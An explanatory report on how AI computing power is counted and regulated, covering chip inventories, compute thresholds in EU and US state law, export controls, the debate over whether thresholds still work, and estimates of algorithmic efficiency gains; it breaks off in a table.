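# Tracking AI computing power as data centres spread and algorithms become more efficient

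## What AI compute is and why governments want to count it

"Compute" means the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised processors called AI chips, which are housed by the thousand in data centres. Most government efforts to track AI development start from these chips because they are physical objects that someone has to make, buy and supply with electricity, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm and leave little trace.

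Nobody can say precisely, from public information, how many AI chips exist, where they are, who owns them and what they are doing. Chip designers know what they have shipped, owners know where their own machines are, and the companies that rent those machines know what they run on them. The closest thing to an overall count comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles estimates, with wide error ranges, from company accounts, customs records, building permits and satellite images.

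Tracking AI compute involves four questions that are easily confused: how many chips there are, where they are, who owns them and what they are used for. For example, the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is the second-largest in the world by computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database of large sites. Oracle owns the hardware and OpenAI rents it. Satellite images cannot show whether the chips are training a new model this week or answering users' questions, which is often what a regulator would most like to know.

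### Chips, clusters and the work they do

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, but Google also designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has its Trainium series. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the Nvidia H100 sold for about $34,000 on its release in 2022, and that a typical AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. It also explains how few companies can make these chips. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the leading chips, three firms supply most of the fast memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most complex machine in the process. Huawei, which lost access to TSMC under US export controls, is the main exception, with roughly 6% of the chips in 2025. This narrow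 supply chain is much of the reason counting AI compute looks feasible.

A cluster is a group of AI chips on a shared network that can work on one job. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to respond to requests. A single request takes far less compute than a training run. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a US law journal, points out that a system with hundreds of millions of users can, over time, use several orders of magnitude more compute in inference than in training. Inference compute, which training totals leave out, also matters more to a model's ability than it used to. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have improved results by letting models use more compute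 on intermediate steps before they answer.

### Capacity and totals

The word "compute" has two senses, and existing rules use both. It can mean capacity, which is the number of operations that a chip or cluster can perform per second, or the total number of operations that a job has used by the time it ends. The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication. Capacity is measured in FLOP per second, and a training run's total is measured in FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, capacity would be the car's top speed.

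Chips differ greatly in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, a database of shipments, therefore measures capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on specifications on paper, and it can mislead for inference because memory and the links between chips also limit how fast a model runs. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times while capacity in 8-bit operations, the basis of H100-equivalents, grew only 2.6 times.

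The total compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that peak the job achieves (its utilisation), and the time in seconds. For example, a developer might train on 20,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's speed as 1,979 teraFLOP per second at 8 bits, or 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Utilisation is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data; this example assumes 40%.

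20,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is slightly more than 10²⁶, the threshold in Californian law. At 30% utilisation, the same chips running for the same three months would total 9.2 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. The total also depends on the number format. As a rough rule, halving the precision of the arithmetic doubles a chip's speed, so a developer who trained with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation would reach only about 6 × 10²⁵. An outsider who has counted the chips in a building and identified the model of chip knows the first two factors in the calculation, but the rest depend on how the chips are used.

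Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. No company with around a billion users would put all its chips on a single training run, but if OpenAI had done so at 40% utilisation, it would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 hours.

### What the public counts can and cannot tell

The stock is the best known of the four. By the end of 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, with a combined capacity that was, by coincidence, also about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that 16 million were in service, assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and operation, but the length of the delay is a guess. Most of the sales estimates have uncertainty intervals that span a factor of about two. The figures also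 go out of date quickly, because the capacity that the industry adds each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's TPUs through its partner Broadcom reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a tenth of all the capacity that the designers had sold by the end of 2025.

Data on location is less complete. In September 2026 Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute; it has since grown to 99 sites. For much of the rest, the country may be known but not the address. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. These records are also incomplete. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that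 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold over 70% of global AI compute, and that Google alone holds about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That is half the share in the customs-based estimate, and smuggling probably explains much of the gap, because the ownership figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that these amount to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Counting the median estimate of 660,000 would add about 3% of the world stock to China's holdings. The two figures also cover different periods, so they would not match exactly even if smuggled chips were counted.

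Use is the hardest to establish. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers, own very little of the hardware they depend on, so they barely appear in the ownership figures. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. SpaceX, which owns the largest known site, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. These estimates cover only who has access to the chips. Even less information is available about what the chips are used for, though reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between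 inference and research (including training).

### What a count is for

Counting compute has its most immediate consequences in export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and for a long time enforcement depended mainly on whether a chip had entered the country. That test is now inadequate because Chinese companies can rent chips located elsewhere. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that roughly a fifth of China's compute in November 2026 came from chips that Chinese companies used remotely in other countries. Epoch AI leaves such chips out of its smuggling estimates because they were not smuggled.

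A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this remote use. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it has reason to know that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". These units measure capacity as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need more than six months to reach even 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule also adds up capacity across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the limit simply by dividing the chips between buildings. To apply the rule, officials need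 to know who the customers are, and an inventory of chips does not include that information.

Energy planners need much less information. They need to know where a site is and how much IT power it has, but not which company is training which model there. IT power is the electrical power a site can supply to its computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts with overheads, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Actual consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

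Verifying an international agreement to limit the most powerful AI systems would be the most demanding use of a compute count. No such agreement exists. If states ever reached one, each would want evidence that the others had no undeclared clusters and that the declared ones were used only as their owners had said. Inspectors would need to know how much compute exists, where it is, who owns it and what it is used for, in countries that might have good reasons to hide this information.

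Then there are the rules for powerful models, which depend on the total that a training run has used.

### The model thresholds now in law

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. Legislators have based these thresholds on training compute because more of it generally yields a more capable model and developers can estimate it before training begins.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings additional duties. The 20,000 chips in the example above would reach that threshold in about a week. A provider may contest the presumption by showing that its model does not present such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission may also designate other models itself,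 and its guidance lists autonomy and tool use among the deciding factors. The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had made no commitment to update it.

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It comes from SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes SB 53 as the first state law to require standardised safety and transparency disclosures from developers of the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.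 Compute is no longer the only test in either state. New York originally defined a "large frontier developer" by compute, then replaced that definition with California's, annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first threshold of this kind to take effect. It required developers to report models that they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

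Even where a compute threshold is clear, it may be unclear which computation counts towards it. There was no agreed standard for measuring training compute when *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared, and most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from broad data. The EU counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the generation of synthetic training data, so a published estimate can put a model below 10²⁵ FLOP even though its total under EU law is higher than that.

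Three changes are making AI compute harder to count. As algorithms become more efficient, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed compute threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover. Distributed training lets a developer split a training run between several distant sites, so no single building needs a cluster large enough to attract attention. Modular data centres, assembled from factory-made units that already contain the chips, power supply and cooling, could put capacity at sites much smaller than the giant campuses that public databases track best.

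## Two views on whether compute can still be counted and is worth counting

Researchers disagree about how far these changes undermine efforts to count AI compute. Supporters of counting think that compute is still the easiest part of AI development to observe, and that the companies using the most of it will remain the ones most worth watching. Critics think that the number of operations behind a model is a poor and worsening guide to what the model can do. Some also expect governments to lose the ability to track those operations.

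Much of the dispute is about compute thresholds rather than chip inventories. A government could know exactly how many chips a company has and still not know which of its models are dangerous.

### The case for counting

The fullest case for counting compute is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024). They compared compute with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and concluded that compute is by far the easiest to govern. They describe it as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, with a concentrated supply chain.

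Compute is detectable because large clusters take up a lot of space and use a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking. The building for such a cluster can cost billions of dollars, and its owner needs permits and a grid connection. Sites have since grown much larger, and those in Epoch AI's database now average about 160 megawatts of IT power. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial building. Finding a data centre is also only weak evidence of AI work, because most large ones did mainly ordinary computing when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

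A chip is excludable because whoever physically holds it controls its power supply and network connection, and so can keep others from using it. A chip that is busy with one job also cannot do another, whereas any number of people can use a copied algorithm at once. The US government, for example, tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Because all access to a chip goes through its holder, a regulator trying to count compute always has someone to ask.

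Compute can also be measured. Inspectors can count chips and look up each model's speed, memory and bandwidth. Talent has no comparable measure. Citation counts, for instance, vary between fields and favour older scientists. Computing capacity is easier to measure than the total compute used in a training run, which depends on how the developer ran the chips.

The supply chain is also concentrated, with a single company dominating some steps. Newcomers cannot easily enter, because the most advanced chipmaking machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Almost anyone who assembles a large cluster outside China has bought the chips, directly or indirectly, from one of a few designers. Sastry and colleagues compared this supply chain with that of nuclear technology, where between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of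 exporting states, tries to control. If governments can track uranium enrichment under those conditions, tracking AI chips looks feasible.

The case for counting compute depends on its importance to AI. Sastry and colleagues pointed out that the compute used to train notable models had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. Developers paid for this growth because it produced better models. Research on "scaling laws" has found that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its developer adds compute, data and parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Caputo (2025) adds that regulators can use these laws to predict roughly what kind of advance a new model will bring and prepare for it.

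Sastry and colleagues also explained why governments cannot wait until models are finished to regulate them. A single copy of a model needs little compute to run, and a thief can copy it, so its users may be impossible to trace. Training a dangerous model, by contrast, requires a large and visible installation.

### What its supporters concede

Sastry and colleagues did not claim that this would last. They argue that compute is most useful to regulators when a given ability takes a lot of it, when it is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. All three conditions are weakening, because algorithms are becoming more efficient, better chips make each operation cheaper, and training may become distributed. Training a model to a fixed level of performance therefore becomes "somewhat less governable" each year.

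An inventory of large computing clusters would already fail to alert regulators to the training or modification of some models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures better than any human could, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a thousandth of California's threshold. A team removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 with one GPU and $200.

Sastry and colleagues defended counting compute by distinguishing a fixed level of ability from the best level available. The compute needed to match GPT-4 falls every year, but the compute needed to build the best model has kept rising. As long as that continues, only a few companies can afford to compete at the frontier, and governments can identify them by their compute. Others will eventually reproduce what those companies have built, using hardware that nobody monitors. Sastry and colleagues wanted society to use its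 larger, governable supply of compute to develop defences before then.

This claim is more modest than the four properties suggest. It implies that counting compute can help a government anticipate new AI abilities and prepare for them, but cannot permanently prevent a given ability from spreading.

### How concentrated compute is now

Current figures support the claim that there are few parties to watch. Five companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and one of them, Meta, holds about a tenth of the world's total, or 2.3 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Only some of these owners are also among the developers that use the most compute. Epoch AI estimates those developers' capacity at the end of 2025 as follows:

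| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These medians add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably in service. If chips typically take two quarters to go into operation rather than one, only about 12 million were in service, and the share rises to 51%. Either way, a great deal of AI compute is outside any frontier programme. Epoch AI suggests that companies running freely downloadable models and smaller developers use some of it. Much of the rest goes to image generators, biology, robotics and Instagram's recommendation systems.

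So a regulator could question every leading developer and every major owner with about ten letters. But ownership figures alone would mislead the regulator. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that Meta split its own about equally between frontier AI and recommendations. A data centre's users can also change while its chips stay in place. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, a direct competitor that is now part of SpaceX.

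Use of compute may become more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI gives a deliberately simple illustration: if the two started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. This is hardly a forecast, because growth on that scale would need enormous investment, but it shows that compute can become more concentrated even as AI spreads to more users.

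### Why critics distrust the number

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made the most detailed case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. Small models were overtaking much larger ones. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best small models rose from 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker attributed much of this to cleaner data and better training techniques, which add little or nothing to a model's total FLOP.

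These comparisons weaken the case for counting compute somewhat less than they seem to, because they rank models by parameters, and training a small model on far more data raises its compute. They do show that size alone is a bad guide, and that a threshold set for one generation of techniques may not suit the next.

Hooker's second argument is that compute may be a poor predictor of dangerous abilities. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but legislators care about whether it can help someone write malware or make a pathogen, and such abilities may improve erratically as compute increases. Code generation has scaled fairly predictably, but many other skills have not. To justify a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, a legislature would need evidence that some particular danger appears at about that level, and Hooker found that no government had offered any.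 A threshold would also treat two models with the same total compute alike, even if only one of them had been through safety training.

Hooker also found the rules easy to evade, because legislators had not specified what to count. Some models consist of many specialised parts, only a few of which work on any given request, and many products pass a request through several models in turn. The rules did not make clear whether to add up the compute for all the parts and models. President Biden's executive order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the training material and still produce a model that was good at biology.

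One of Hooker's complaints, that the thresholds applied to almost no existing model, is out of date. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. The worry now is that the EU's threshold will cover many models well behind the frontier.

### The compute that a training total leaves out

In 2025 Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind updated the criticism in a joint article. They wrote that when the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute, and more pre-training compute reliably produced a better model. They identified three ways this had stopped being true.

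Some computing operations now add more to a model's abilities than others. Pre-training is followed by post-training, in which developers refine a model's behaviour and skills, sometimes by teaching it to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that was probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. The reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for pre-training. The same amount of extra pre-training would have achieved almost nothing, so a total that counts all operations equally understates what the reasoning model can do.

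Some of the relevant compute is missing from the total. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute, but only because someone had already trained the teacher. Most rules count only the student's training. Developers also use models to write training data. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, this took about a quarter as much compute as all of its pre-training. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the Biden order did not. Neither clearly covers the compute used to train models that grade other models' answers, or the compute that models now use to build practice environments for each other.

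The last problem is inference, because users can improve a finished model's results by giving it more time to reason or connecting it to tools such as a web browser. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold could thereby become as capable as those above it. There are limits, since a model of GPT-4's standard might be unable to make use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. But a threshold that included inference would depend on how each customer used the model, which its developer could not work out in advance.

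Regulators could deal with ordinary efficiency gains by revising their thresholds from time to time. Epoch AI argues that this is not enough when the training process itself keeps changing, because nobody knows how much each new use of compute contributes. The definition of training compute also gets harder to apply. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether a developer should count operations twice after a failed run restarts from a saved copy. They also ask what should happen when a model above the threshold produces a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold.

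These are strong objections to using total training compute as a measure of a model, but much weaker objections to counting chips. Post-training, distillation, synthetic data and inference all run on the same hardware, so a developer who relies on them still needs capacity that an inventory would include. If anything, the growth of inference makes capacity more informative, because a company with more chips can get more out of each model. However, current law requires that capacity to be assigned to a particular model, which an inventory cannot do.

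### Splitting the work up

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the entity-based proposal, has also questioned whether governments will be able to see the compute. He did so in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He uses "decentralized" mostly to mean distributed training by a single developer.

The essay's example is a know-your-customer rule, which would require data centres to identify only those customers using enough compute to train a powerful model, since checking everyone would be a huge burden. Ball observes that anyone who knew this threshold could avoid the checks by splitting a training run into pieces, perhaps as few as three or four, and running each at a different data centre, below the threshold. Each data centre would be complying with the law and would have no reason to report anything.

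He was cautious about how likely this was. The chips in a training run must constantly exchange updates, and distance slows the exchange. Writing shortly after September 2024, he did not know whether a run could span data centres with different owners or different types of chip, and he thought it unlikely that training would ever spread to millions of home computers. He also did not expect the leading American companies to hide their work. He was confident that the technique would improve because so many people wanted it. Large companies were short of power at any single site, universities and start-ups wanted to pool their machines, and Chinese developers had to make do with fewer chips.

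Heim responds that splitting training across providers to stay below a compute threshold at each would be hard to do quietly if legislators set the threshold just above today's models. Each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times the compute of the last, so a developer training the next one would have to find more than ten providers with spare capacity. His argument depends on legislators keeping the threshold up to date. If they leave it alone while algorithms improve, a developer needs fewer operations for the same ability, and so fewer providers.

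Ball also argued in an earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that thresholds reward developers for using less compute, which makes the thresholds obsolete sooner. The effect is probably small because, as Sastry and colleagues note, developers already have very strong reasons to economise on compute, their largest expense.

### What critics would regulate instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to companies. In their sample wording, a developer is regulated if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They prefer this because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology, and because legislators can understand a budget more easily than a training process. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, since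 their products change quickly and a failure in one part of the firm can make a safe product dangerous.

Regulating the company would also cover dangers that don't depend on any one model's size. A developer might let a rival state steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run dozens of small models together as a system more powerful than any of them. A rule about models above 10²⁶ FLOP might not cover any of these dangers.

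The proposal has weaknesses, some of which Ball and Ramakrishnan raise themselves. A company could split its spending between subsidiaries, although courts have long experience with that trick and so few companies are involved that it would be obvious. The harder problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, beyond making society more resilient. The proposal would also still involve counting compute. They suggest the trigger could be spending on compute alone, and an official checking that figure would want to know how many chips the company was using.

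Another option is to regulate models according to what they can do in tests. Hooker recommends an index that combines compute with several measures of performance, including tests for the dangers that worry a government. The top 5–10% of each year's models would receive closer scrutiny, so the standard would change as models improve, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to median income. Epoch AI and its co-authors also favour more testing, alongside compute.

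Tests have a serious flaw if they are the only trigger for regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours compute thresholds, argues that tests cannot cover every risk an advanced system might pose.

### California's combination

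Legislators have so far mixed these approaches. Three US states have laws that require safety frameworks from frontier developers, according to ARI (2026). California's SB 53, for example, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, also exceeds $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have further duties, such as publishing a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks.

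An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, combined compute and money differently. Its final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost at least $100 million to train. Ball noted that the cost requirement would have raised the compute threshold automatically as computing became cheaper.

A large developer under SB 53 must meet both the compute test and the revenue test, so the revenue test can only reduce the number of developers covered. That addresses the complaint that thresholds will eventually burden small companies, but it does not extend coverage to capable models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however rich their developers. A well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell would also be exempt from the additional duties, although Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it.

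### A filter for deciding which models to examine

Supporters of thresholds say that critics expect too much of them. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler replied directly to Hooker. They agree that compute is a crude guide to ability and an even cruder one to risk, so they would use a threshold only as an "initial filter". A model that exceeds it would get further scrutiny, including tests of its abilities, and the results would help decide what precautions its developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise holds that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

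A filter has to be easy to use and available early. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start, and a cloud provider can check the figure without learning how the model works. Test results aren't available until there is a model to test, and the number of users is unknown until release. Some researchers have proposed "effective compute", which adjusts the total for improvements in algorithms, but regulators would first have to agree on a measure of performance and might need access to a company's secrets to apply it.

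Even critics give some support to thresholds understood in this way. Epoch AI and its co-authors accept that compute can help identify which models deserve scrutiny, and they expect the most advanced abilities to keep coming from the developers who spend the most on compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the same case on the grounds that, up to GPT-4, the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

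A filter can still miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024 but almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the upper end, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, twice California's threshold.

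Even so, Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and never, as far as they knew, much more than 14% for a large model. That reason has since weakened. By 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan were citing estimates of 10–20% for post-training, and Epoch AI thought reasoning training could soon make up most of the total. The EU's decision to count everything now looks better, though it is harder to apply.

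How much the misses matter depends on what a government wants the filter for. A rough measure is good enough for tracking the most advanced developers, because they use so much compute that they will exceed almost any threshold. But the filter will not catch every model with a particular dangerous ability once developers can build such a model with less compute than the threshold.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on three questions of fact. The first is how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this decline the most widely discussed threat to the whole approach, and its speed determines how long a government has between an ability's first appearance and its spread to developers too small to notice. The second is whether a developer can split a large training run between small sites. If so, a rule applied to one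 facility at a time will not work. The third is how much capacity already goes unnoticed because it is in places that public databases don't cover and officials don't monitor.

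## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers find better model designs, training methods or data. If they can match last year's 10²⁵ FLOP model with a third of the compute this year, efficiency has risen threefold. Estimates of the annual rise range from about 2 times to 60 times, which makes it hard to set a threshold. The compute needed for a given capability falls to a hundredth of its starting value in a little over four years if efficiency rises 3 times a year, or in about 18 months if it rises 20 times a year.

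### Reading the rate from past models

Most estimates of this rate are based on existing models. Researchers need each model's release date, a measure of its ability and an estimate of its training compute. The datasets are small because developers often keep the compute secret and tests of ability tend to become too easy within a year or two.

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 each year. It comes from a 2024 paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper covers only pre-training, and its data end before developers began teaching models to reason, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It is shaky even for those years, because the calculation assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI's newsletter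 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports an objection by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. The essay's writer, who worked on the 2024 paper, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 64 each year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the problem of short-lived tests by combining 38 of them. From 1,324 scores they calculated an ability rating for each of 179 models and a difficulty rating for each test, all on one scale. This let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then related each model's rating to its training compute:

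ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how strongly ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year while k stays the same, the compute needed for a given rating falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

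That estimate depends heavily on k. To measure k, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that differed in size but shared a training recipe, and only three families, all from Meta, had enough public data. The first two imply that the compute needed falls by factors of 5 and 4 a year. The third, Llama 3.1, implies a factor of 20, and they could not explain why. Their full range is a factor of 1 to 50 a year.

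Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, made fewer assumptions. For each of 13 levels on an index that averages ten tests, Scher identified the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those records shows how fast training compute falls for later developers matching an existing ability. The models dated from March 2023 to September 2025.

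The slopes ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, with a median of 16. Scher's average, weighted towards levels with more data, was 57 times a year, rounded up to 60 in the title. Without the level that had the slope of 30,000, where the line covers less than seven months, the weighted average falls to about 25. After considering other research, Scher judged the rate to be 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

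### Why 3 and 60 can both come from careful work

Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the capability is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models distilled from stronger ones, whereas Scher included them, arguing that followers will use existing models whenever they can. Scher's choice makes more sense for a government worried about the spread of a dangerous capability, since the danger is the same however the follower saved compute. But Scher's rate is a poor guide to how fast the leaders would advance on a fixed amount of compute.

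The estimates also cover different periods. Scher's data include the first reasoning models, which brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests, according to Epoch AI's essay. But Scher scored these models at their highest effort and counted only training compute, so part of the apparent saving was compute that had moved from training to inference.

Errors in compute estimates can also exaggerate the fall, because a method that looks for the model that used the least compute at each capability level will tend to find models whose compute outsiders have underestimated. Early versions of Scher's analysis put the fall at about 200 times a year because a couple of database entries were wrong. Short intervals magnify such errors. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued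 for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, which is implausible. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

Critics of the post suspected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44 times and the median stayed at 16. The main critic then withdrew the claim about the two models but still considered the method unreliable.

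Comparisons between individual models also give different rates. Scher found that one model from the Chinese developer Alibaba beat another that was seven and a half months older with about a tenth of the training compute, which is consistent with the high estimates. Epoch AI's essay compares GPT-3 with a recent small OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute, which implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of only 2 to 5 a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4 a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

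Efficiency in running models is a separate quantity. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates, giving priority to one based on inference, and estimated that this efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Annual fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× (1.5–64×) |
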